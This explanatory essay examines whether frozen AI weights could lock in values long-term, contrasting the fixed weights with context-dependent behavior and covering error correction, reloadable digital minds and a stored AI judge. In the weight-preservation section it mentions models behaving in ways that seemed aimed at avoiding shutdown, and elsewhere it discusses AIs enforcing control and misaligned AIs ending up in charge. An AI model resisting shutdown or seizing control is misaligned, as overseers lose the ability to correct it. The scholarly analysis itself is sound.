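# Frozen Model Weights and Value Lock-In When AI Behavior Depends on Context

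## What is fixed when a model's weights are frozen

Value lock-in is the possibility that a narrow set of values comes to govern a civilization for a very long time, with little chance of being displaced. Human societies have mostly escaped it so far, partly because rulers die and their successors think differently. Some writers on the long-term future argue that advanced AI could remove this safeguard. A digital mind is a file of numbers that its owners can copy exactly, protect from damage and choose never to retrain, so its original priorities might last for millions of years. Others reply that the same file can produce very different behavior depending on the text it is given. How far the two positions conflict depends on what stays the same when a developer freezes a model.

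### Weights, training and context

Today's chatbots and AI agents run on neural networks, programs in which many simple units pass numbers to one another through connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and training sets these weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), the network works through examples, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. The first stage, pre-training, covers billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalizing the rest. The priorities the finished model shows result from its trained weights, whereas in ordinary software developers would write them in line by line.

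Running a trained model, which researchers call inference, does not change its weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the usual sequence using an imaginary coding assistant: the developer trains it, freezes the weights, evaluates it, and releases it, and users then work with the frozen version for months. Developers do update their products, often with further training, so in current practice the weights are frozen only between updates. The lock-in literature instead imagines a freeze with no planned end.

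A model's behavior also depends on its context. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, defines context as the set of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model has before it when it generates output. Besides the user's question, this includes the operator's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, retrieved documents, the conversation so far and notes from earlier sessions. Small details such as a file's location carry information, since a file named test_utils.py suggests one purpose in a folder of tests and another in a folder of core code. Models also recall a given fact less accurately as the context grows. When a model works as an agent, using tools in a loop, every step produces material that may go into the context of the next one.

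Freezing a model's weights fixes only one component of a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. An operator can rewrite the instructions, connect a new tool or change the input filter without changing the weights.

### From contexts to probabilities

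Let θ (theta) stand for all the weights together, c for a context and y for an output. A model is then a function, P_θ(y | c): the probability of output y given context c under weights θ. The model builds its output one token at a time, and each token joins the context for the next, so for an output of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on

P_θ(y | c) = P_θ(y₁ | c) × P_θ(y₂ | c, y₁) × P_θ(y₃ | c, y₁, y₂) × …

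At each step the software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, so the same question put twice to the same weights can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that even at zero temperature, the commercial services most people use to reach these models do not give reproducible results. Freezing θ therefore fixes the probability of every output in every context as long as the sampling settings stay the same and the system running the model does the same arithmetic.

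Frozen weights θ fix the model's output probabilities for every possible context, including those no one has yet supplied. But θ does not determine which contexts the model receives. That depends on users, operators and events, and in an agent, also on the model's own earlier outputs.

A toy example, with invented numbers, shows the difference. Suppose a government gives a model authority over emergency measures, and officials ask it to approve the suspension of next month's election. In context A the model has the constitution and the bare request. In context B it has the same constitution and the same request, after forty pages of other material. Adding up the probabilities of all the outputs that amount to approval gives

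- P_θ(approve | A) = 0.01
- P_θ(approve | B) = 0.30

Copying a model's weights exactly preserves its probability of approving the suspension in each context, but doesn't determine which context the copies run in. If a thousand data centers each run an exact copy, every copy has a probability of 0.01 in context A and 0.30 in context B, because every copy is the same function. About 10 of the thousand will approve the suspension if they all run in context A, and about 300 will if they all run in context B.

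The model's overall approval rate depends on how often each context occurs. Suppose it approves 1% of cases in context A and 30% in context B. If A occurs 99% of the time and B 1%, the overall rate is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.0129, or about 1.3%. If the two contexts become equally common, the rate rises to 15.5%. An observer who tracked only the approvals might well conclude that someone had retrained the model.

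There is a mathematical reason why that conclusion would be tempting. Most language models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of blocks. In each block an attention layer gathers information from across the context and hands it to a small ordinary network, whose first step is to multiply it by a grid of weights W. Let A(x) be what the attention layer hands on for a token x alone, and A(C, x) what it hands on when some further text C is present. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that, in the simplest case, a block with weights W and the text C gives exactly the same output as a block without the text and with weights W + ΔW, where

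ΔW = W (A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

This is easier to see with single numbers in place of the grids, such as the invented values W = 2, A(x) = 3 and A(C, x) = 4.5. With the text present, the block computes 2 × 4.5 = 9. The formula gives ΔW = 2 × 1.5 × 3 / 9 = 1, and applying the new weight of 2 + 1 = 3 to the token without the text also gives 3 × 3 = 9. Nobody could tell from the output alone whether the model had taken in a text or an engineer had changed the weight from 2 to 3.

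Unlike the engineer's permanent change, the text's effect lasts only while the text is present. Dherin and colleagues stress that the hardware never computes ΔW; the stored weight remains 2 throughout. The size of ΔW also varies with the token x, so a passage of text does not generally correspond to one new set of weights. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) extend the result to later blocks, to every position in the text and to more realistic block designs. They checked it on simple regression tasks and left large models to future work. The equivalence is algebraic and holds even for an untrained network. It shows that context can act like a change of weights, but experiments are needed to measure how large that change is on a question such as the election.

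### What counts as lock-in

In everyday use "locked in" suggests one outcome that nobody can alter. The definition that matters here is looser. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a long analysis of whether artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human) could make institutions last, say that a feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at some time if two things hold:

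- before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run;
- after that time, the uncertainty is significantly smaller, with "a much smaller set of possibilities" that have non-trivial probabilities.

Lock-in requires the set of likely outcomes to shrink, but more than one can remain. If ten constitutional orders each have a 10% chance of prevailing in the long run, and an event leaves three of them sharing 97% of the probability, that event is a lock-in even though nobody knows which of the three will win. A locked-in world can also keep changing. William MacAskill, who adopts the definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), gives the example of a society confined to a narrow range of changing trajectories, such as cycles of boom and bust. He adds that there is no sharp boundary between lock-in and weaker ways in which early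 events shape later ones, because the definition's terms "notable" and "significantly" have no exact thresholds.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman intend the probabilities in the definition to be those that an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilizations like ours, while still treating things like the weather as random.

They apply the general idea to values. In global value lock-in, powerful actors who could once have ended up with many different values all come to hold values from a much smaller subset, and there is very little chance that any powerful actor will adopt values from outside it. The lock-in is permanent if it lasts until the civilization ends. They also count lock-in that ends sooner, provided it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how good the future is.

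Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines lock-in differently, as the point when key aspects of a civilization's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this definition because it requires deciding who is able to change what, which is hard to settle for beings whose makers built them to dislike certain changes. Frozen weights illustrate the difficulty. Their owner could retrain the model tomorrow, so on one reading nothing is locked in, but if the owner is nearly certain never to do so, the range of likely futures has still narrowed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that their looser definition has the drawback of putting a rash decision to entrench today's opinions in the same class as a thoughtful society that has reflected at length and is unlikely to change its mind.

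### The lock-in argument and the reply

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lasting institutions of this kind are feasible, and mostly leave aside how likely they are. MacAskill restates the case with the weights in plain view: store copies of them in several places, and reload the original to check on its successors. Put as briefly as possible, the argument runs:

1. An AI system's weights carry its values.
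2. Weights are digital data, so their owners can copy them exactly and, with error correction, keep them unchanged for millions of years.
3. If experience alters a running system, its owners can return to the saved copy.
4. Systems with these weights could hold enough power that no rival could displace them.
5. Therefore the values of those in power could stay within a narrow set for millions of years.

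Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call their claims about preserving information and defending against outside disruption solid. They are somewhat less sure that developers could give AI systems the intended values and that the systems would keep them.

The reply draws on research into present-day language models. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between pairs of options, sometimes with no surrounding task and sometimes in the course of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The choices shifted with the task far more than they did with rewording or temperature, although the models' broad ranking of outcomes from different domains survived. The paper is about how to evaluate current models, and its bearing on the far future is an extrapolation. With that extrapolation, the reply runs:

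1. What a model does depends on its weights and its context together.
2. The same weights can yield different choices on matters of value in different contexts.
3. A system that acts in the world has to take in new contexts, and nobody can fix in advance what all of them will contain.
4. A perfect copy of the weights preserves the map from contexts to choices, and leaves open which choices follow.
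5. Therefore keeping the weights unchanged is not enough to keep the system's values in force.

The reply is consistent with exact copying. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman already grant that error correction protects the storage of data and the running of programs, but does not prevent changes that arise when a system correctly processes what it learns. The disagreement is about what "values" means in the first line of the argument and the last line of the reply.

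### Weights, behavior and values

Three things could stay the same over a million years, and checking each one requires a different test.

An engineer can test whether two sets of stored weights are identical by comparing the files digit by digit. This requires no judgment about ethics or psychology.

Behavior is what the system actually does, and it can change while the file stays identical, as it did in the election example when context B became more common. The file can also change while behavior stays the same. Swapping two units in one layer of a network, along with all their connections, produces a different file but the same outputs, aside from rounding. The function P_θ(y | c) describes what the system would do in every context, including those it will never encounter. Frozen weights fix this function, while behavior includes only what the system does in the contexts it actually encounters.

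Values here are the priorities that a system's choices express across situations. Whether a language model has values in any deeper sense is disputed, but even in this thin sense they are distinct from behavior. If the forty extra pages in context B report that floods have closed a third of the polling stations, and the constitution allows a two-week delay in such a case, the toy model's 0.30 may reflect the same respect for elections as its 0.01, applied to different facts. If the forty pages instead add no relevant fact and merely present the request as part of a script for a video blog, it is much harder to find one set of priorities behind both numbers, although the weights have not changed.

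Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman face the same problem in distinguishing drift from an appropriate response to new information, and they answer that it depends on the goal. Looking at the same two numbers, someone who wanted elections held on schedule whatever the circumstances could count the flood decision as a failure, while someone who wanted as many citizens as possible to vote could count it as a success.

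## Digital people restored from saved copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, developed one version of the lock-in argument in a 2021 series of blog posts on why this century might be the most important in history. His version concerns digital people, which are computer simulations of particular human beings that live in virtual environments and think and work much as the originals did. Nobody knows how to make one yet, but the argument requires only a mind that its owner can save as a file and load later, and language models already meet that condition.

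### A society that resets itself

Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021) describes a community of digital people that forms its own government, which then turns authoritarian and repeals their basic rights. The head of the government gets hold of the virtual environment's source code and rewrites it so that certain facts, such as who is in power, can never change. Whenever such a fact is about to change, the environment blocks the action or returns to an earlier state. Someone outside could still hack or destroy the server, but after a long period of space settlement, anyone who wanted to might be light-years away. Karnofsky adds that a wiser society could use the same mechanism to protect basic rights or keep dictators out.

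A rule like this needs a test for change. The environment can easily check who holds an office by comparing names, but checking whether an ideology has survived is much harder, because citizens may keep reciting a creed while coming to mean something else by it.

If the environment is completely closed and its computers make no errors, a society reset to last year's state will relive exactly the same year, reach the same forbidden change and be reset again, forever. The year can turn out differently only if something is different, such as a random number, a message from outside or a deliberate edit, and then nobody can be sure what will happen.

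In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Karnofsky considers what stopped the many emperors and dictators who wanted to keep their societies as they were, and whether it would stop a digital government. Rulers died, a lot changed when they handed power to children or allies, and one generation replaced another. Governments could see and control only a small part of what went on in their territory. In a digital society, whoever runs the server can watch everything, and a ruler could staff the police with copies of himself. Bad harvests and shortages also upset past societies, which needed far more resources than digital people would. Most governments today also want to improve things, but Karnofsky expects the room for improvement to shrink as technology matures, which would make keeping things fixed more tempting.

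It is unclear how much ending death would contribute to lock-in by itself. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* cites evidence on both sides. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, while an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without aging. Both can be true if most dictators lose power before aging would end their rule, but a few regimes are secure enough for their leaders to die in office. In that case, immortality would most help regimes that had already dealt with coups and revolts.

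Karnofsky also thinks that lock-in becomes more likely the more time passes. To stay open, a society has to keep wanting openness indefinitely, while a few years under a government that wants lock-in could be enough to bring it about. If the chance of lock-in each year is q, the chance that a society is still open after n years is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in a thousand, that chance is 37% after a thousand years and less than 0.005% after ten thousand. But the calculation assumes that q never falls. An open society could work to lower it, and Karnofsky himself describes a possible future in which people deliberately act to preserve diversity and even randomness.

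Karnofsky calls his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". For the claim that stability could last billions of years, he relies on *Value lock-in notes* (2021), informal notes that the physicist Jess Riedel wrote while working at Open Philanthropy. Riedel later wrote *AGI and Lock-in* with Finnveden and Shulman. The notes claim that if stable, goal-oriented AGI exists, it could permanently fix its own goals. Karnofsky applies this conclusion to simulated humans, who lack the stable goals that the notes assume.

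### Why human values drift

A human society's values change for several reasons, and saved copies address only some of them. The table lists causes that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss and the conditions under which each would stop.

| Cause of change | Example | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | A new leader has different views from the last | Minds that do not age, with copies in many places |
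| New generations | Young voters replace old ones | A population with little turnover |
| New technology | Farming favored hierarchy over equality | No major inventions left to make, or one coalition so dominant that no invention could unseat it |
| New media | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | The same |
| Contact with outsiders | Soviet party members saw that people elsewhere were richer and happier | A world government or something close to it |
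| Learning and experience | New experiences shift the intuitions that make up a person's values | Values that sit apart from the rest of the mind, or frequent resets |

The last row is the hardest for digital people. Humans seem to hold their values as a scattered mixture of rules of thumb, intuitions and habits of thought, so there is no separate part of the mind that an engineer could protect while the rest kept learning. People also adopt beliefs that justify what their society requires of them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the example of monarchies, which may be more stable when subjects hold a religion that supports the king. A faithful simulation of a human would presumably need such justifications too, whereas they suggest that an AI system built to share an institution's goal would not.

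They see two drawbacks in using brain emulations to carry values into the future. First, humans drift in ways that serve no purpose. Second, human goals are partly selfish, so copies of one person could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. If a dictator used copies of himself to police his subjects, for example, each copy might want to be the dictator.

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) argues that evolutionary pressures would favor groups of related emulations whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups could coordinate far better than humans do. But the copies would have to be willing to make that sacrifice, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say only that it may be possible to modify emulations to be more single-minded and drift less, or to compensate for their failings with strong institutional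 control.

Brains strengthen and weaken their connections as they work, so a simulation that left this out would not be a normal human mind. A digital person therefore begins to depart from the saved file as soon as it starts running, which is why Karnofsky's scenario needs resets. A frozen language model, by contrast, can run for years without departing from its saved weights.

### How error correction works

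Saving a mind for a million years requires protection against faulty hardware. Computers store everything as bits, each a 0 or a 1, and noise can flip a bit, which Pauly (2026) calls an error in *Lecture 9A*. The simplest protection is to keep several copies of each bit and take a majority vote.

Suppose every stored bit has a 1% chance of flipping, independently of all the others. Ordinary hardware is much more reliable than this, but the figure makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Call the chance p. With three copies, the vote goes wrong only if at least two have flipped, and the probability of that is

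3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

With five copies, at least three have to flip:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 0.00001, or 0.001%

Seven copies reduce the error rate to about 0.00003%. Each additional pair of copies cuts it roughly thirtyfold, so a modest increase in storage makes errors far less likely.

A mind is a large file, though. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 16 trillion bits, and with five copies about 160 million of them would still come out wrong. With 25 copies, the chance of even one wrong bit in the whole file is less than one in a million. Finnveden thought that storing 25 bits for every useful one would seriously handicap a civilization that did this with all its data, but would be a small burden for one that did it only with a few crucial files, such as the minds of its decision-makers.

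Even the most reliable archive needs an institution that keeps repairing its copies. Suppose the 1% is the chance that a bit flips in a century, and that every hundred years someone compares the 25 copies and corrects any bit that differs from the majority. Over a million years, or 10,000 rounds of repair, the chance that the file has even one wrong bit stays below 1%. If instead nobody repairs the copies for 10,000 years, about 43% of the bits in each will be wrong, and a majority vote among all 25 will give the wrong answer for roughly a quarter of the file.

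**Codes for storage and transmission.** Engineers can get the same protection with far less storage by adding check bits, which record facts about groups of data bits. Take the four data bits 1, 0, 1, 1 and add three checks, each of which is 0 if its group contains an even number of 1s and 1 if it contains an odd number:

- bits one, two and four contain two 1s, so the first check is 0;
- bits one, three and four contain three 1s, so the second check is 1;
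- bits two, three and four contain two 1s, so the third check is 0.

Now suppose noise flips the third data bit, leaving 1, 0, 0, 1. When the computer recounts, the first check still passes, but the second and third fail. Bit three is the only data bit in both of those groups and not in the first, so the computer flips it back. Each of the seven bits causes a different pattern of failed checks when it alone is flipped, so the code can repair any one error. It uses seven bits, while three copies of the data would take twelve.

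Longer codes do much better. According to the noisy-channel theorem, a sufficiently long message can have as small a chance of error as its sender likes, in exchange for a fixed proportion of extra bits. For independent flips with probability p, the largest share of the stored bits that can carry data is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At p = 1% this comes to about 0.92, so in principle 9% more storage is enough, while 25 copies require 2,400% more. The theorem does not provide a way to build such a code, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that today's best codes come close to the limit.

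**Computing without errors.** A running mind also has to calculate, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. The remedy is to divide the calculation into parts, run each part several times on different hardware, and pass the most common result to the next part. If r runs of a part leave it with an error rate of about e^(−kr), where k depends on the hardware, then a calculation with w operations will have about w × e^(−kr) errors. To keep that number constant as w grows, r has to grow in proportion to log w, so the total work is proportional to w log w. At the thirtyfold rate in the example above, a calculation a thousand times longer needs only about four more runs of each operation.

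The hardware that counts the votes can also fail. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, drawing on John von Neumann's work from the 1950s, say the procedure can keep such failures to a small fraction of the units.

An error-correcting code can't recover a file if a meteor destroys the only computer that holds it. Keeping copies in many places and replacing any that are lost protects against this. Such disasters are also easy to notice, unlike a stray flipped bit. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then wipe out the information. Deliberate action includes sabotage from inside. Formation Research, a group that studies how to prevent harmful lock-in, suggests adding random noise to the weights of an AI system that has locked in its control, although it expects that this would usually make the system worse at everything else too.

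All of these methods depend on data being discrete. *Digital vs analog error correction* (2020) illustrates why with a component designed to receive either 0 or 10 volts. If it receives 8 volts it puts out 10, and if it receives 3 it puts out 0, so each step removes small disturbances. If 8 volts were a legitimate value, the component could not detect the error. Nearly all AI systems today run on discrete numbers, so their weights meet this condition.

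The other assumption, that errors are independent, is more fragile. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a common cause, such as a flaw in the copying software, corrupts a given bit in all five copies at once. The vote then goes wrong about 0.1% of the time instead of 0.001%, and adding copies with the same flaw does not help. Voting also cannot repair a mistake that was already in the file when its owner saved it. It cannot catch a change of mind that comes from correctly processing new information, because no hardware has failed.

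### What developers preserve today

A modest version of the saved copy already exists. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its released models, interviewing models about their development and use, and recording their preferences. Saad's *Model weight preservation* (2026), an essay on what the policy could achieve, lists several motives for it. Models had behaved in ways that seemed aimed at avoiding shutdown, which is a safety risk. Models might also have welfare, and the company did not want to rule out future options permanently.

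Saad welcomes the precedent but doubts that keeping the weights would help any being associated with the model to survive. He compares weights to DNA. If a future laboratory used his DNA to create people, those people would not be him, however well they lived. He grants that the comparison is imperfect, since weights encode a model's psychology and DNA does not encode a person's. But he thinks the existence of an exact psychological double in a distant galaxy would not mean that he had survived either.

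The entities that could survive might instead be particular pieces of hardware running the model, or particular conversations, and storing one copy of the weights preserves neither. Storing the weights is certainly cheaper than keeping all the hardware a model runs on. Saad asked three chatbots to estimate the costs, and they gave rough figures of under $100 a year for one set of weights and six to eight orders of magnitude more for the hardware.

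Whether a restored copy is the same person as the original matters less for lock-in than for welfare. An institution that wants its judge to rule the same way next century only needs the restored judge to have the same dispositions, even if it is a different individual. A dictator who wants to stay in power personally has more reason to worry, because the restored ruler may be someone else with his memories.

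Saad also assumes that the psychological states a model picks up in conversation are slight compared with those in its weights. This matters for lock-in because an archive of weights captures nearly everything about how the model will act if he is right, but much less if context has large effects on the model's choices.

Storage also has to cover the model's architecture and the code that runs it, both of which Saad includes in "weight preservation." Thinking Machines traced the varying answers that commercial services give at zero temperature to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which the code adds numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

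A busy service processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added, which slightly changes the results. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that small difference can decide which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. Thinking Machines put one question about the physicist Richard Feynman to the same model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. After it rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical.

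Two working machines with identical weights can produce different results because they were serving different numbers of users. This complicates error correction, since a system that compares their results bit by bit will report a fault where none exists. An institution that planned to run every step several times and take a vote would first have to make its arithmetic reproducible. There is a known way to do this, though it slows computation, so the problem does not refute the lock-in argument.

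### Immortal things that change

Robin Hanson, an economist whose book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a future economy of emulated people, doubts that immortality produces stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. He adds that software, which also does not age, still "consistently rots". He doubts that AI systems will have a separate module for their values that the rest of the system does not change. He also expects any power that came to dominate Earth to face competition from alien civilizations in roughly a billion years.

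Software is a better comparison than human institutions, because a firm's values change largely as its people come and go. The bits of an old program do not decay if someone maintains them. The program stops working because programmers keep modifying it, or because the machines and other programs around it have changed while it has not. Error correction prevents neither problem. A reset can undo the modifications, but it makes the mismatch with the surroundings worse.

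Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes on the economics of AI, similarly doubts that groups persist in roughly the same form and with the same power over very long periods. He accepts that AGI could make some forms of value lock-in more likely. He thinks lock-in soon after human labor becomes obsolete is plausible, but unlikely in a strong form. He also leans against trying to bring it about, partly because he thinks this could restrict innovation and let the whole system decay.

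Karnofsky's posts don't directly address rot. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mainly claim that lock-in is feasible. Barnett's doubts about its likelihood don't count against that claim, but his point about rot does, because an institution that decays from within will not last however well it preserves its files. Their fallback is that a civilization willing to give up growth and technological progress could remain stable on Earth for millions of years. That would remove much of the change an old system has to adapt to, but it would be a large sacrifice, and it would ruin a society with ambitious rivals.

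### Competition between societies

Hanson's main objection to Karnofsky is about competition from rivals. In *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* (2021), he argues that Karnofsky treats the digital world as a kind of afterlife, cut off from the work that keeps it running. In a competitive economy, digital people would do nearly all the work, including building the computers and supplying the power, and most would have to work most of the time to pay for their own existence.

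Erasing such a population and restoring copies from generations ago would be "crazy expensive", because the old copies know how to work only in the old world. Spying on citizens and restricting their news take resources too. Societies without these controls would outgrow the ones that kept them. Hanson also expects digital workers to have limited careers and then be replaced by younger, more flexible minds. If so, the turnover that Karnofsky hoped to eliminate would return for economic reasons.

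Small reductions in growth can add up. Suppose, for illustration, that an open society grows by 5% a year and an otherwise identical closed one by 4%. After a century the open society's economy is 2.6 times as large, and after five centuries about 120 times. Once growth stops, however, the gap stops widening, and a control that uses up 1% of output leaves a society only 1% poorer. Hanson accepts that technological change will eventually almost stop, but expects working practices and relations between organizations to keep changing even then.

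He allows two exceptions. A world government would have no outside competitors, and a society that could defend itself with very few resources would have little to fear from them. Karnofsky discusses both in his reply and adds other ways military competition might end. The first country to automate scientific research might gain the equivalent of a several-century lead within months. The great powers might divide up the galaxy and commit to staying out of one another's territory. Space settlements might also be easier to defend than to attack.

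Hanson replied that if lock-in depends on a world government or cheap defense, digital minds have little to do with it. Karnofsky said that under those conditions he would worry far more about lock-in with resettable minds than with today's technology, because resettable minds give a temporary ruler many more ways to make his power permanent. He added that some features may be possible to lock in without much competitive disadvantage. In the modern era, governments with very different ideologies and human rights records have remained economically and militarily competitive with one another, so competition evidently leaves some room for choice.

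Karnofsky thinks the long-run outcome may be predictable even if no government chooses what to lock in. Competition could fill the galaxy with the most productive and aggressive beings, who might do little except strive for resources. He regards Hanson's picture of a population that works constantly to survive as an example of this kind of future. A narrow set of values would still prevail, but no saved copy would be needed to maintain it.

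Hanson and Karnofsky come closest to agreeing on how much a reset would sacrifice. In a comment beneath Hanson's post, Karnofsky called the full reset an extreme case, useful mainly as an aid to intuition, and suggested that a government could reset all the minds while keeping specific information such as research results. That would sacrifice much less than starting over. Formation Research instead proposes regular restarts to prevent lock-in, arguing that a restarted ruler's goals would no longer match the state of the world and that rivals could exploit the mismatch. Keeping the research would reduce the mismatch, but the restored minds would have to study it before using it, and minds like ours can change their values as they learn.

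## An AI judge reloaded from stored weights to interpret a constitution

A government that resets every mind it rules loses most of what those minds have learned. The most detailed lock-in proposal tries to avoid this loss by resetting only some of them. The institution stores an unchanged copy of an AI that understands its founding rules, and runs it whenever it needs to interpret those rules or check on the other AI systems, which keep learning. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman worked out the design in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, and MacAskill later condensed it into four steps.

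### MacAskill's four steps

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill assumes for the sake of vividness that one power dominates the world after AGI arrives. It could be a country, a company, an alliance or a world government. Suppose it wants to lock in a constitution, which may be very complex. It could then:

1. train an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal;
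2. give that AGI the power to enforce it, either by letting it run the country or by building all military and police AIs so that they obey the constitution, stop anyone from building disloyal ones, and consult the AGI when the text is unclear or in dispute;
3. store copies of the AGI's weights in several places, so that no single accident destroys them all;
4. reload the original to check that the AIs enforcing the constitution have kept their original goals while learning and updating their own weights.

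MacAskill compares the last step to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking them what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court. In Forethought's short summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he adds that the ghosts' views would be decisive.

Madison's career shows why it matters which copy the institution stores. In 1791 he told Congress that the Constitution gave it no power to charter a national bank, while Hamilton maintained that it did. In 1816, as president, Madison signed a bill chartering one, having decided that years of accepted practice had settled the question. A copy of Madison stored in 1791 might well have concluded that the president had abandoned the text, though the president would have said that he had learned something.

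MacAskill doesn't think the proposal requires a single dominant power, though one makes it easier to picture. One country could follow the four steps at home, and the result would last if that country later came to dominate the world or kept a stable share of power. Two countries could also build AIs to enforce a treaty between them. Each would need to verify that the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty, which might become possible if researchers learned to read an AI's goals from its weights.

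The founders could also make their government secure in stages. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, and then use those twenty years to gain forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly argue that an institution can add stability gradually, as its technology improves and its members become surer of what they want to keep.

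Companies already write constitutions for their models, and training a model to follow one is a modest version of MacAskill's first step. In a method called Constitutional AI, a model criticizes and revises its own answers using written principles. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes Anthropic's 2026 constitution as contrasting clear rules, which are predictable and easy to check but cannot anticipate every situation, with judgment, which can adapt to new ones. Founders who wanted their constitution to last would face the same choice, because rules would eventually fail to cover a case, and nobody could tell from the text alone what an AI relying on judgment would decide.

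These documents are not locked in. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) objects that Anthropic's constitution is not really a constitution, because the company writes it, interprets it, enforces it and "can rewrite it tomorrow." To lock in its values, MacAskill's dominant power would have to give up the ability to rewrite its constitution, or be nearly certain never to use it.

### Storing a mind instead of a text

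Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain why an institution would store a judge and not just a constitution. A stored mind can answer questions that the text doesn't settle. The Bible, for example, has shaped the world for many centuries, but nobody can ask its writers what they would have thought about a moral problem raised by a new technology, and they did not write down enough of their views for anyone to work it out. If an institution's founders can simulate human brains, they could store themselves. Otherwise they could build an AI and discuss unusual cases with it at length, until it understood both the rules and their purpose. They could also leave it a large archive about themselves, from which it could predict what they would have said.

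The rules could be of many kinds. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention making future decisions democratically, banning certain weapons of mass destruction, honoring a particular religion, and always doing what a particular group of people would have wanted.

All this assumes that the founders can give an AI the goal they intend. This is the alignment problem, which nobody has solved. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the version needed for lock-in is easier than the general one, for three reasons. First, an AI of roughly human ability would be enough. Second, a dominant institution could ban unaligned AIs, so its own AI would not have to compete with them and could be designed with slow and expensive methods. Third, the AI's values would only have to be close to the founders'. For example, an AI that enforces a weapons ban can get a borderline case wrong as long as it stops every flagrant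 violation.

They suspect that people could solve this easier problem with enough time and investment. They expect misaligned AIs to end up in charge if developers build AGI without solving it, which would spoil the founders' plan without returning the world to normal.

### Why a perfectly preserved judge can still drift

The reply to the lock-in argument is that unchanged weights do not guarantee unchanged choices. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman anticipate much of this. They grant that error correction cannot stop changes that come from processing data correctly. A system with a mission in the real world has to process a lot of data, learning many facts and revising its rules of thumb as it meets new problems. If its goals are mixed in with the rest of its thinking, some of that learning might change them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such changes could turn out to be extremely rare,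 but they do not want to rely on that.

They single out changes in the meaning of concepts as especially hard to handle. Most goals refer to things in the system's picture of the world, such as voters, weapons or prayer. If the system's concept of one of these changes, it is unclear what happens to the goal. Researchers call it an ontological crisis when the change is so severe that the new picture no longer contains the things the goal was about. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a milder form of this problem for present-day models. A constitution's writers have a particular understanding of words like "harm" and "honesty", and as the use of AI changes what those words mean in practice, the fixed text fits the world less and less well.

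In *AGI and Lock-in*, while discussing whether something like a computer virus could evolve by accident, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that AI systems would still vary because they work in different contexts or have received different histories of inputs. They expect this variation to be relatively small, and expect resets, supervision and testing to reduce it. This is a guess about systems that do not exist yet. If the variation is small, a reloaded judge will give much the same ruling whatever it has read; otherwise, the institution has to control what the judge reads as carefully as it guards the weights.

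### Goals kept in a separate file

The need for such precautions depends on how the AI is built. In an online discussion of the work that Forethought later published, a reader, Jim Buhler, raised the case of an AGI whose goals are cleanly separated from the rest of its mind, for instance as an explicit formula that scores possible outcomes. He asked whether lock-in would not then be the default, with no need for a special institution to maintain it.

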